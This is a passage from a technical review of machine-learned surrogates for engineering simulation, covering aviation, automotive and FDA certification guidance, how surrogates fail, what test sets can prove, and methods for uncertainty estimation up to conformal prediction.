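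The output of other AI tools can be easier to check. In a trial on a wing spar, Tan had an AI system write a program that generated the spar's geometry. The geometry passed all 23 automatic checks, which were fixed in advance, at the first attempt. An engineer can check a spar's dimensions with little computing and without knowing how the program produced them, whereas the usual independent check on a surrogate's predicted pressure field is another simulation.

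How to qualify a surrogate is much less clear than when to do so. Developers of airborne software qualify tools under DO-330, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-215. The required rigour depends on how the tool could affect the software and on the software's assurance level. Broadly, the developer writes requirements for the tool's behaviour in its intended use and shows that the tool meets them. For the fuel tank, a requirement might be that the surrogate's fleet average stays within 0.05 percentage points of the solver's for any tank within declared limits. The developer would still need convincing evidence that this holds for every such tank, and DO-330 contains little guidance on how to show that for a trained network.

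Tan adds that qualifying a tool does not establish that a computational model is adequate for its use. The manufacturer would need separate evidence that the solver behind the surrogate calculates the fuel temperature correctly.

A surrogate on board an aircraft is a component, so it falls under development assurance rather than the tool rule. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a close relative of such a surrogate, a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The developers aim to satisfy both draft ED-324 and DO-178C, the established standard for airborne software. They design the network's algorithm with Scade, a modelling tool for safety-critical software, and load the trained parameters separately as data. This sensibly leaves the software to conventional methods and the parameters to learning assurance.

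They also attach a confidence interval to each performance requirement. Suppose the average weight error has to be below 2% and the test gives 1.9%. The team draws many new samples from its test cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average each time. If 95% of these averages lie between 1.7% and 2.1%, the test has not shown that the requirement holds, even though 1.9% is below the limit.

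A network that estimates the stress in a wing could be certified under the first issue of the standard if a wrong estimate had at most major effects. If a control system relied on the network to keep loads within the wing's strength, the assurance level would almost certainly be above C, which the first issue does not cover.

### Other authorities and industries

In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles rather than requirements. One is to treat models that are fixed after training differently from models that keep learning in service, which is close to EASA's position. Another is to build on industry consensus standards, so delays to ARP6983 hold up both authorities. The two already share a method for qualifying software tools, since the FAA recognises DO-330 in its Advisory Circular 20-115D.

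ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in the electronic systems of road vehicles but not the strength of the body. The older standard for those systems, ISO 26262, handles tools much as EASA proposes to. Engineers ask whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely they are to catch it. The two answers together determine how much confidence they must establish in the tool. A draft on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440, whose title does not limit it to cars, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's slides.

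A surrogate that predicts how metal folds in a crash comes under a different law, EU Regulation 2018/858 on vehicle approval. The regulation lets manufacturers replace certain physical tests with simulation if they have validated the mathematical model against physical tests. It does not seem to have been written for trained networks, and it is uncertain how an approval authority would treat one.

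The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in adapting methods for assessing the credibility of simulations to AI. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about drugs has seven steps. The applicant states the question and the model's exact role, rates the risk, plans, carries out and documents the credibility work, and then judges whether the model is adequate for that role. As in NASA's and ASME's schemes, the risk rating combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision.

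The FDA's examples include a model that alone decides which patients can go without close monitoring after receiving a dangerous drug, and one that checks how full the vials are on a production line, where staff also measure a sample of vials independently. The FDA rates the vial model as lower risk because of the staff's check. EASA's wording would give no exemption for checking only a sample, but the FDA's scheme gives partial credit for it, which would suit the fuel tank case better.

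This guidance covers drugs and biological products, so implant engineers cannot simply apply it. The FDA's 2023 guidance on simulation for medical devices is for models based on physics or other first principles, and a purely data-driven surrogate of a hip implant seems to fall outside both documents.

| Document | Written for | A surrogate it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | Learned models in aircraft and air traffic equipment, up to DAL C | An on-board estimate of wing stress with limited safety effect |
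| NPA 2025-07 (proposal) | AI that assists or cooperates with people in aviation | The same estimate, if the crew act on it |
| DO-330 / ED-215 | Tools for developing and checking airborne software | A stand-in for the aircraft in tests of flight control software |
| EASA's position on AI tools | AI tools in approved organisations | The fuel tank surrogate |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in a road vehicle's electronic systems | An estimate of battery temperature while driving |
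| FDA draft guidance (2025) | AI evidence about drugs | A fast copy of a model of how the body absorbs a drug |

All of these apply to surrogates only by extension. The documents that address surrogates directly come from the field of simulation: NASA's handbook, which names machine-learned surrogates, and the UK Military Aviation Authority's example about reconstructing the original model. The worked use cases in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper range from landing guidance to corrosion inspection, but none replaces a flow or structural solver. The closest ones predict climb and descent rates and estimate engine thrust and emissions.

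More specific guidance from EASA may come from its work on trustworthy AI tools. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by EASA representative Waller on the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027, shows these tools as a separate strand beside the rulemaking and the concept paper. In the meantime, applicants have to settle the matter project by project. In Issue 02, EASA says it may refer to the concept paper in a Certification Review Item, which records how the agency will handle a particular question on a particular aircraft.

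## How do surrogates fail, and what can a test set show?

A low average error on held-back solver runs would not be enough to qualify a surrogate, because the surrogate can still fail in several ways. Most of these arise because engineers train surrogates only to make the error small on average.

### Moving to unfamiliar cars

The most thorough evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Siemens and Stanford, studied five networks trained on the same 436 simulations from DrivAerML, a public dataset of variations on one notchback car. Transolver and GeoTransolver rely on attention. X-MeshGraphNet passes information between neighbouring points of a mesh. DoMINO and GINO are neural operators, a type of network designed to turn a whole shape into a whole field. The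 team trained GINO and used publicly released, already trained versions of the other four.

It then tested them on four other public datasets. DrivAerNet++ contains production-style fastbacks, notchbacks and estates, and SHIFT-SUV contains quarter-scale sport utility vehicles. AhmedML and WindsorML contain simplified car-like blocks. The datasets also differ in solver, turbulence model and flow conditions. The table gives the error in surface pressure before any adaptation, measured as in the airliner study.

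| Network | DrivAerML (48 held-back cars) | DrivAerNet++ | SHIFT-SUV | AhmedML | WindsorML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transolver | 4% | 102% | 73% | 104% | 79% |
| GeoTransolver | 4% | 127% | 85% | 99% | 74% |
| DoMINO | 19% | 79% | 69% | 124% | 152% |
| X-MeshGraphNet | 28% | 119% | 111% | 204% | 90% |
| GINO | 27% | 87% | 58% | 104% | 79% |
| Each car's true average pressure, everywhere | – | 77% | 89% | 88% | 69% |

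On this measure, predicting zero pressure everywhere scores 100%. The last row shows a slightly better dummy prediction, which beat the networks in 16 of the 20 combinations. Drag predictions were no better, with GeoTransolver's error rising from 0.8% on the familiar cars to 50% on DrivAerNet++ and 199% on the SUVs.

Differences in car shape did little to predict these errors. The team measured the distance, averaged over the surface, from each car to the most similar car in the training set. The typical distance was 0.018 body lengths for DrivAerML's own held-back cars and 0.020 for DrivAerNet++, yet Transolver's error rose from 4% to 102%. Much of the error therefore probably comes from other differences between the datasets, such as the solver and its turbulence model. Some of the error on WindsorML may come from its axes, which the team left as released. A different axis points up in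 that dataset, so the networks in effect received the cars lying on their sides.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on a few new runs. For GeoTransolver, the most accurate of the five on its home dataset, it had this effect on the pressure error:

| Dataset | No new runs | 1 run | 10 runs | 40 runs | 80 runs | Trained from scratch on the same 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
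| DrivAerNet++ | 127% | 37.5% | 20.5% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 17.2% |
| SHIFT-SUV (79 runs at most) | 84.5% | 34.1% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| AhmedML | 98.8% | 33.8% | 14.8% | 8.3% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| WindsorML | 74.4% | 45.7% | 24.4% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 9.7% |

Ten runs remove most of the error, but even 80 do not bring it back to the 3.7% that the network achieved on its original dataset. On DrivAerNet++ the error levels off at around 16%. In a separate experiment, the same architecture trained on that dataset alone had an error of about 17%, so the dataset may be hard for this network.

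The last column is discouraging for anyone hoping to buy a pretrained surrogate and adapt it. With ten new runs, fine-tuning beat training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons across the five networks. It also reduced accuracy on the original data. After fine-tuning on ten DrivAerNet++ cars, Transolver's error on its original cars rose from 4% to 35%. The team's remedy, Georeplay, keeps training on old cars that resemble the new ones, and applies the updates from the old cars only when they point in roughly the same direction as the updates from the new cars. In that example, Georeplay held the error on the original cars to 10%, with the same accuracy on the new ones.

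Training on a wider mixture of datasets helps only with the kinds of data in the mixture. When the team left one of the five datasets out of training, the network's error on that dataset was 6 to 20 times that of a network trained on it.

### Bad patches under a good average

A surrogate can also fail locally on a perfectly familiar shape. *HiLiftAeroML*'s 4.5% is an average over runs, but each run's figure is itself an average over the surface. Suppose the pressure error is 2% over 99% of a wing and 30% over the remaining 1%, next to a shock (a sudden jump in pressure where air slows from supersonic speed). If the pressures are of similar size everywhere, the error for the whole wing is

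$$\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.02^2 + 0.01 \times 0.30^2} = 0.036$$

An engineer who sees only the 3.6% figure would not know about the 30% one. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) also reports errors for restricted regions, because smooth flow fills most of the domain and dominates the total. *Where the Error Lives* (2026), a study of flow around bodies inside a box, reaches the same practical conclusion that engineers should check errors region by region before replacing validated simulation with a surrogate.

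The hypersonic study points out that a small error in a predicted value can come with a large error in its slope. This matters because friction and heating at a wall depend on how steeply the speed and temperature change with distance from it. For example, an error ripple of height 0.001 that repeats every 0.01 units of distance has a slope of up to $0.001 \times 2\pi/0.01 \approx 0.63$. Training a surrogate to predict accurate values does not limit these slope errors.

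### From a field to one number

Engineers add up the field to get the quantity of interest, and errors can cancel or pile up on the way. To a first approximation, the error in drag is

$$\delta C_D \approx \sum_i g_i \, \delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the error at patch $i$ of the surface and $g_i$ is how strongly that patch affects the drag. The signs matter. Take 10,000 patches that contribute equally. If each has an independent random error of 5%, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by about $5\%/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05\%$. If every patch is 1% too high, the total is 1% too high. The second network has a field error five times smaller and a drag error twenty times larger.

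*Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design* (2026) found that, for wings, a lower error in the surface flow did not always mean a lower error in lift or drag. With ten SUV runs, Nerrise and colleagues got lower errors in both pressure and friction by fine-tuning DoMINO than by training it from scratch, but the drag error was 3.9% with fine-tuning and 1.3% with training from scratch.

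Chavare's first bumper surrogate reproduced the general course of the crash, but its error grew in the late time steps. The engineer needs the peak intrusion, which occurs at the final step, so an error averaged over all time steps includes many early ones that are irrelevant to it.

Correlation is another statistic that can flatter a surrogate. Say the solver gives drag coefficients of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32 for three cars, and the surrogate gives 0.27, 0.29 and 0.31. The correlation is perfect. But $R^2$ measured directly against the solver's values (1 for an exact match, 0 for doing no better than always predicting the average) is

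$$1 - \frac{3 \times 0.01^2}{2 \times 0.02^2} = 0.625$$

*Ground-Wing* (2026), a benchmark for wings flying close to the ground, reports both versions for this reason. An engineer can tolerate the offset when only ranking the three cars, but not when comparing a car with a legal limit.

### Buckling and stall

Some structures have more than one correct answer. If you compress a slender column beyond its critical load, it buckles to the left or to the right, and tiny imperfections decide which. Suppose the training data contain as many left bends as right ones, each of size $d$, for practically the same input. The average squared error of a prediction $f$ is then

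$$\tfrac{1}{2}(f-d)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f+d)^2 = f^2 + d^2$$

This is smallest at $f = 0$, so the best-trained network predicts a straight column, a shape the loaded column will not keep. More data of the same kind would not help. *Bi-FORK* (2026) describes this averaging and proposes a generative model that produces one valid outcome at a time. The model works on buckling beams, among other problems. A crash engineer has reason to worry about the same averaging, because two bumpers of nearly equal thickness may fold differently, and an ordinary network would tend to blend the two folds.

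Stall is a similar case, but with only one right answer. A wing's lift rises with the angle of attack until the air separates, and then it may drop sharply. The airliner runs are 2° apart. If a wing stalls at 15°, the runs at 14° and 16° show that the flow changed between them but not at what angle, and a smooth fit will probably slope gently from one to the other. The prediction is then worst near the stall, the region that matters for safety.

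### When an optimiser looks for the errors

An optimiser searches for designs with the best predicted result, so it tends to favour designs that the surrogate overrates. Suppose 1,000 candidate cars all have a true drag coefficient of 0.300, and the surrogate's random errors have a standard deviation of about 1%, or 0.003. The lowest of the 1,000 predictions will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations below the truth, at 0.290, and the engineer will see a 3% improvement that does not exist. The problem is worse if the surrogate's errors grow away from its training data, because the search can move to designs where the errors are large.

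In *ShapeBench*, Stanford researchers Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) tested optimisers on 103 aerodynamic design tasks. One of their surrogates, NeuralFoil, has an average drag error of 0.37% against a conventional solver on aerofoils with attached flow. When they optimised an aerofoil for its ratio of lift to drag, the surrogate and the solver disagreed by about 9% on the best design, and by up to 18% on designs tried along the way. Part of that gap comes from dividing lift by a small drag. They also note that the surrogate is least reliable at the edge of its range, where the optimisers tended to go. On a task of minimising a car's drag, every optimiser reported very low values for cars with an implausibly drooping rear. Nobody could check those values, because the training simulations came as static files under a restricted licence, with no solver to run.

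In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026), removing a constraint on the network's confidence estimate improved the predicted objective for a short landing by 17%, but the confidence estimate fell almost to zero. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) optimised cars for a 30% cut in drag, then re-simulated 20 of them for each of several methods. The surrogate's average error in drag coefficient ranged from 0.041 to 0.061. For a car with a drag coefficient of 0.3, the intended cut is 0.09, so these errors are about 46% to 68% of it.

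Surrogates can also underestimate a design's performance. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) compared several ways of choosing the training shapes and measured each surrogate's $R^2$ against the solver along the optimiser's path. It was 0.20 with random shapes, 0.33 with a wide Latin hypercube and about 0.96 with shapes from a generative model. The surrogate trained on random shapes predicted a lift-to-drag ratio of 4.9 for its final design, while the solver gave 5.8. That design was still worse than those the optimiser found with the other surrogates.

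### What papers report

Readers of surrogate papers often can't tell which of these problems apply. Semenova (2025), in *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI*, mapped 20 recent publications, on topics from storm surges to materials, onto a common checklist. Most used pointwise error to evaluate the surrogate, and few examined how well it served its intended task. Eleven of the 20 entries record no uncertainty estimate, seven record some form of one, and in the other two it depends on which method the user picks.

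Two papers in the sample appear twice, which leaves 18, ten of them without an uncertainty estimate. One entry is a chemical model of a fuel, which is a "surrogate" in a different sense. The sample is too rough to give a precise rate, but the general picture fits other accounts. *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (2026), a longer review, reports a lack of standard benchmarks and limited access to data and code. Semenova, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *SMRS*, the published version of the first review, call for a reporting standard that covers sampling, model choice and evaluation. Tangsali and colleagues add that good calibration, a correct ranking of errors and a response to unfamiliar shapes are separate properties, so no single score can cover them.

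### What a clean test can prove

A test set can still prove something definite, even about a network that nobody can interpret. First the engineer decides what counts as a failure, for example a drag more than 2% from the solver's. Let $p$ be the unknown share of cases in which the surrogate fails. If the engineer tests $n$ independent cases, the chance that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. Now suppose all of them do pass. Values of $p$ for which this would happen less than 5% of the time are hard to believe, so the upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the value that satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

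$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Cases tested, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a surrogate passes all $n$ test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is more than about 30. Nerrise and colleagues used ten test cars for three of their four new datasets. Ten cars are enough to show that a network with a 100% error is useless, but an adapted network that had passed on all ten could still fail on a quarter of such cars. One failure among 300 cases raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

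Whether a 1% bound is good enough depends on the use, because it limits how often the surrogate fails but not how badly. In the fuel tank analysis, the worst failure would be a flight that is flammable throughout but that the surrogate classifies as safe. If 1% of flights were like that, the surrogate would underestimate the fleet average by a full percentage point, while the allowance is only 0.09 points. Lowering the bound to 0.09% takes about 3,300 flights without a failure, a third of the 10,000 that the rule already requires.

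The calculation also assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the cases in use. If a surrogate passes on 300 saloons but always fails on estates, and 5% of the cars in use are estates, its true failure rate is at least 5%, and testing more saloons would not reveal it. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) shows this effect in a surrogate that predicts droplet sizes in tiny fluid channels. The average error was 5.3% on randomly held-back rows of its own data table and 11% on measurements from other publications, and no statistic computed from the inputs alone identified the rows where it failed. An optimiser also breaks the assumption because it does not choose designs at random, so testing the designs it proposes is more informative.

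Engineers can also weaken a test set's evidence by reusing it to choose among networks. A network that fails on 3% of cases has a 5% chance of passing 100 tests by luck. If a team tries 20 such networks and their failures are unrelated, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes, and the team will pick that one. The bound is valid for a network fixed before anyone looks at the test results.

Finally, the cases have to be independent, and many test sets contain fewer independent cases than they appear to. The 360 airliner runs cover ten angles of attack, so they could come from as few as 36 different wings. If the surrogate is wrong about a wing at one angle, it is likely to be wrong at the next. If we count wings instead of runs, a clean result would give a bound of 8% instead of 0.8%.

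Time steps are the extreme case. Chavare trained on 85 of the 90 bumper runs, which leaves five for testing. The engineer wants to know how the surrogate will do on the next beam, and for that the test set provides five observations and an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. Each run has at least 90 time steps, so counting every step as a test case would give 450 cases and a bound below 0.7%. But the steps within a run are not independent. If the surrogate folds a beam the wrong way at step 40, every later step of that run is wrong too, and a run that goes well adds 90 successes on one beam. Simulating more beams would add observations, but saving the results more often would not.

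## How can a network state its own uncertainty?

A test set with no failures bounds how often a surrogate fails across all cases, but an engineer assessing one bumper wants an error band for that bumper. Several methods attach such a band to each prediction. They differ in how much computation they need and in what the band measures. The second difference is easy to overlook because all of them report the band as a plus-or-minus.

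### Training the same network several times

The simplest method is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions disagree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) turned this into a standard recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Every network in the ensemble has the same architecture and trains on the whole dataset, but starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different order. Their default is five networks. They also tried an older statistical technique, training each network on its own random resample of the data, and got worse results. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and networks usually do better with more data.

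For $M$ networks with predictions $f_1(x), \dots, f_M(x)$, the engineer computes a mean and a variance:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x), \qquad s^2(x) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2$$

Suppose five networks predict a peak intrusion of 175, 180, 181, 181 and 183 mm for the same bumper. The mean is 180 mm. The deviations from it are −5, 0, 1, 1 and 3, and their squares add to 36, so the variance is 36/4 = 9 and the standard deviation is 3 mm. If the predictions follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, or 180 ± 5.9 mm, which is about 174 to 186 mm.

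Tangsali and colleagues put the typical error of a spread estimated from five values at about 35%, so the true spread could easily be 2 or 4 mm. The usual correction for so few values, which engineering papers tend to skip, replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.78 and widens the band to ±8.3 mm.

The band shows roughly what a sixth network, trained in the same way, would predict, but the solver's result may lie outside it. A wide band is still useful because it shows that the training runs do not determine the answer.

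An ensemble of five networks takes five times the training, storage and evaluations per prediction of a single network. For small problems, this can be a large part of the total computing time. Chavare trained ten networks for the bumper beam in about ten hours on one GPU, compared with roughly 22 hours of solver time for all 90 simulations. For a large car dataset, the solver runs take so much more computing time than training that a few extra networks add little to the total.

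### Leaving dropout switched on

Dropout gets a spread out of a single network. It began as a guard against overfitting. At each training step, the program picks a random share $p$ of the network's units and sets their outputs to zero, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on and ran the same input through the network $T$ times. Each pass has a different random mask and gives a slightly different answer $f_t(x)$. The average is the prediction, and its variance is

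$$\mathrm{Var}(x) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)^2 - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)\right)^2$$

where $\tau^{-1}$ is a constant allowance for noise in the data. The name for this is Monte Carlo dropout.

Using dropout to estimate uncertainty has a Bayesian justification. Many different sets of weights fit the training runs about equally well, and ideally one would average the predictions from all of them, counting those that fit better more heavily. Nobody can compute this average exactly for millions of weights. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout approximates it for a related statistical model, with each random mask acting as one sample of the weights.

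The weakness of dropout as a measure of uncertainty is its rate. If the engineer fixes it at 0.1, the program drops a tenth of the units whether the network trained on 50 runs or 50,000, although more data ought to mean less uncertainty. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, point out that at a fixed rate, training can reduce the spread only by shrinking the weights, which the network needs to fit the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that any sensible approximation to the Bayesian average has to depend on the data, so where nobody has tuned the rates, they find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

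Tuning the rates by trial and error is hopeless for a large network. Chavare's crash surrogate has 25 dropout layers, and trying just three rates in each would take $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, training runs. Concrete dropout learns the rates together with the weights instead. The obstacle is that a unit is either in or out, and a yes-or-no choice has no slope for training to follow. Gal and colleagues replace it with a number between 0 and 1:

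$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $t$ is a small constant, and $z$ near 1 means that the unit is dropped. With $p = 0.1$ and $t = 0.1$, $u = 0.5$ gives a $z$ of practically 0, so the unit stays in, while $u = 0.95$ gives 0.999, so the unit is dropped. Only values of $u$ close to 0.9 give a $z$ in between. Because $z$ now changes smoothly with $p$, training can adjust $p$.

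Training on fit alone would push the dropout rates to zero, because dropping units makes the fit worse. The objective therefore includes a term that pushes them towards 0.5, and in the original derivation this term's influence fades as the amount of data grows. Gal and colleagues tested this on a straight line with added noise. The learned rates stayed near 0.5 with ten data points and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000.

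All 25 rates in Chavare's network started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143. The highest were in the layers that bring the shape of the part into the calculation, which Chavare takes as a sign that the network is most uncertain there. Tangsali and colleagues caution against that reading, since a layer's rate does not directly measure the uncertainty that comes from it. The extra term also needs a weight, although Chavare calls the method hyperparameter-free, meaning free of settings that the engineer has to choose. The weight is 0.001 in Chavare's work and 0.0001 in Tangsali and colleagues', and both values look hand-picked.

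Concrete dropout needs one training run and one set of weights, but it requires repeated passes through the network for each prediction, 20 in Tangsali and colleagues' study and 50 in Chavare's. Both studies leave out the constant noise term, so their uncertainty bands show only how much predictions vary between dropout masks.

### The error that disagreement leaves out

Disagreement among the networks cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Suppose all five bumper networks smooth out the last stage of the crush in the same way, and the solver's answer is 189 mm. They still agree on about 180 mm, and their band of 174 to 186 mm does not include the solver's answer.

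Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore recommend more than the plain spread. Each network has two outputs, a prediction $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value. A large stated variance makes the second term smaller but the first one larger. The best compromise is a variance equal to the average squared error on cases of that kind. The ensemble's total variance is then the average of the stated variances plus the variance of the five predictions. If each bumper network states a standard deviation of 4 mm, the total is $16 + 36/5 = 23.2$ (this formula divides by 5, not 4). The standard deviation rises from 3 to 4.8 mm and the band to ±9.4 mm, which just reaches 189 mm.

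In much of machine learning, this learned variance represents noise, such as the scatter of a sensor. A deterministic solver has no scatter, so for its surrogate the variance represents model discrepancy, the error that remains because, for example, the network learns from a limited sample of points or a smooth function cannot easily follow a sharp fold. Unlike noise, which varies unpredictably between runs, model discrepancy is the same every time and often has a direction, such as peaks that always come out too low. A better network could remove part of it. The formula treats it as random scatter around zero only because this is mathematically convenient.

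More seriously, the learned variance cannot measure the solver's own error. *ConfEviSurrogate* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method for surrogates of ocean, fluid and cosmology simulations, lists coarse grids and systematic simulation errors among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty that its network is meant to capture. But the network has no way to learn the size of these errors. A solver with too coarse a mesh returns the same wrong drag every time, and a network that copied it perfectly would have no leftover error. All the methods in this section estimate $S - f$, the gap between solver and surrogate. They contain no information about $R - S$, the gap between reality and solver, which the engineer has to add from verification and validation.

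### Measuring distance from the training data

Engineers had surrogates with built-in error bars long before deep learning. According to Nemani and colleagues, engineers have used one of these, Gaussian process regression, in design since the early 2000s, mostly to decide which simulation to run next, and have made little effort to check whether the error bars were right.

A Gaussian process starts from the assumption that similar inputs give similar results. A formula called the kernel specifies how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Tangsali and colleagues use this one:

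$$k(r) = \sigma_f^2\left(1 + \sqrt{5}\,r + \tfrac{5}{3}r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r}$$

Here $r$ is the distance between two inputs, in units of a length scale fitted during training, and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation where there are no data. With a single training run whose result is known exactly, the standard deviation at distance $r$ from that run is $\sigma_f\sqrt{1 - (k(r)/\sigma_f^2)^2}$. This is zero at the run, 56% of $\sigma_f$ at half a unit away, 85% at one unit and 99% at two. When there are more runs, the uncertainty is low near each one and rises in the gaps between them.

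For a car surrogate, the raw inputs are millions of surface points, and distances between them mean little. Tangsali and colleagues therefore keep the network and replace only its last layer. The network turns each surface point into a list of features, and the Gaussian process measures distance between features. Comparing a new point with every training point would take far too long, so the process compares it with a modest number of learned reference points. The result comes with two variances,

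$$\sigma^2_{\text{pred}} = \sigma^2_{\text{epi}} + \sigma^2_{\text{res}}$$

where the first grows with distance from the reference points and the second is a learned allowance for model discrepancy. A single pass through a single network gives both, although training is more complicated because it has to fit the network, the reference points and the kernel together.

The features alone determine what the first number measures. Suppose a network trained on fastbacks has learned features that describe the slope of the bonnet and the width of the cabin but not the tail. An estate with the same front end would get nearly the same features as a familiar fastback, so the distance would be small. Tangsali and colleagues name this as the method's main vulnerability.

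Duan and colleagues also get both kinds of uncertainty from one pass, using evidential regression. Their network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a family of possible bell curves. The prediction is $\gamma$, the expected variance of the data is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$, and the variance of the prediction is that figure divided by $\nu$. For $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 32$ and $\nu = 4$, these variances are 16 and 4, or standard deviations of 4 and 2. The method doesn't compare the input with the training data, so its uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar cases depend on the network having learned a sensible $\nu$ for them.

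### From the surface to the drag

Most of these methods give a standard deviation at every point of a surface, but the engineer needs one for the drag. That figure depends heavily on how the errors at different points are correlated, because independent errors mostly cancel in the total, while shared errors do not.

With ensembles and dropout, each network or mask predicts a complete field, so the engineer can compute a drag from each field and take the spread of the drags. This accounts for any correlation between the points. The Gaussian process layer in Tangsali and colleagues' version returns only a variance at each point, so the engineer has to assume that the points are independent. For Tangsali and colleagues' ensemble, the whole-field calculation gave a standard deviation for drag 15 to 22 times as large as the calculation that assumed independence.

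### Predicting the edges of the band directly

A network can also learn the upper and lower ends of an interval as outputs in their own right. The tool for this is the pinball loss. To learn the 95% quantile, the value that 95% of results should fall below, training charges 0.95 for every unit by which the prediction $q$ is too low and only 0.05 for every unit by which it is too high. In general, for a quantile $\rho$,

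$$L_\rho(y, q) = \max\{\rho\,(y - q),\; (\rho - 1)(y - q)\}$$

This works because raising $q$ by a small amount $\delta$ reduces the loss by $0.95\delta$ for each case above $q$ and increases it by $0.05\delta$ for each case below. These effects balance when 5% of cases are above $q$ and 95% are below, so training settles there.

*Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (Jia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the drag coefficient of notchback cars. The network condenses its features for the whole car into one list, from which it outputs the middle value and two positive widths, so the lower end of the band cannot cross the upper one. The method needs one training run and one pass per prediction. It does not assume a normal distribution, and the band can be wider on one side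 than the other.

With a deterministic solver, though, each car has only one true drag, so the "distribution" that the quantiles describe is again the network's leftover error. A network flexible enough to fit every training run exactly would learn a band of zero width and still be wrong about new cars. Jia and colleagues' raw bands had a mild form of this problem, containing only 82% to 84% of the test cars instead of the intended 90%.

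| Method | What the number measures | Networks to train | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement between networks | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| Concrete dropout | Disagreement between random masks of one network | 1 | 20 to 50 |
| Gaussian process layer | Distance from training data in the features, plus learned discrepancy | 1 | 1 |
| Evidential regression | Two variances that the network has learned to output | 1 | 1 |
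| Quantile regression | Spread of errors during training | 1 | 1 |

### Conformal prediction

The numbers in the table have not yet been checked against errors on new cases. The quickest fix is to rescale them. Tangsali and colleagues hold back some solver runs, divide each error $e_i$ by its stated standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and multiply all future standard deviations by the root mean square of these ratios, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum e_i^2/\sigma_i^2}$. If errors are typically three times the stated size, every band becomes three times as wide. This corrects the typical size, but a 95% band still relies on the assumption that errors are normally distributed.

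Conformal prediction drops that assumption. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts. It works with any surrogate, including one without an uncertainty estimate of its own. To get intervals that contain the solver's result in at least a share $1-\alpha$ of new cases, the engineer does the following:

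1. Hold out $n$ solver runs that played no part in training the network or choosing it.
2. For each one, compute the error score $s_i = |S(x_i) - f(x_i)|$.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $\hat q$.
4. For every new design, report $f(x) \pm \hat q$.

The proof fits in a few lines, and *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives it in nearly plain words. Add the new case's own score, which nobody knows yet, to the $n$ scores in hand. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, nothing marks it out, so its score is equally likely to be the smallest of the $n+1$, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The interval contains the solver's result exactly when the new score is no larger than $\hat q$, which (barring ties) means that it ranks $k$-th or lower. The chance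 of that is

$$\frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

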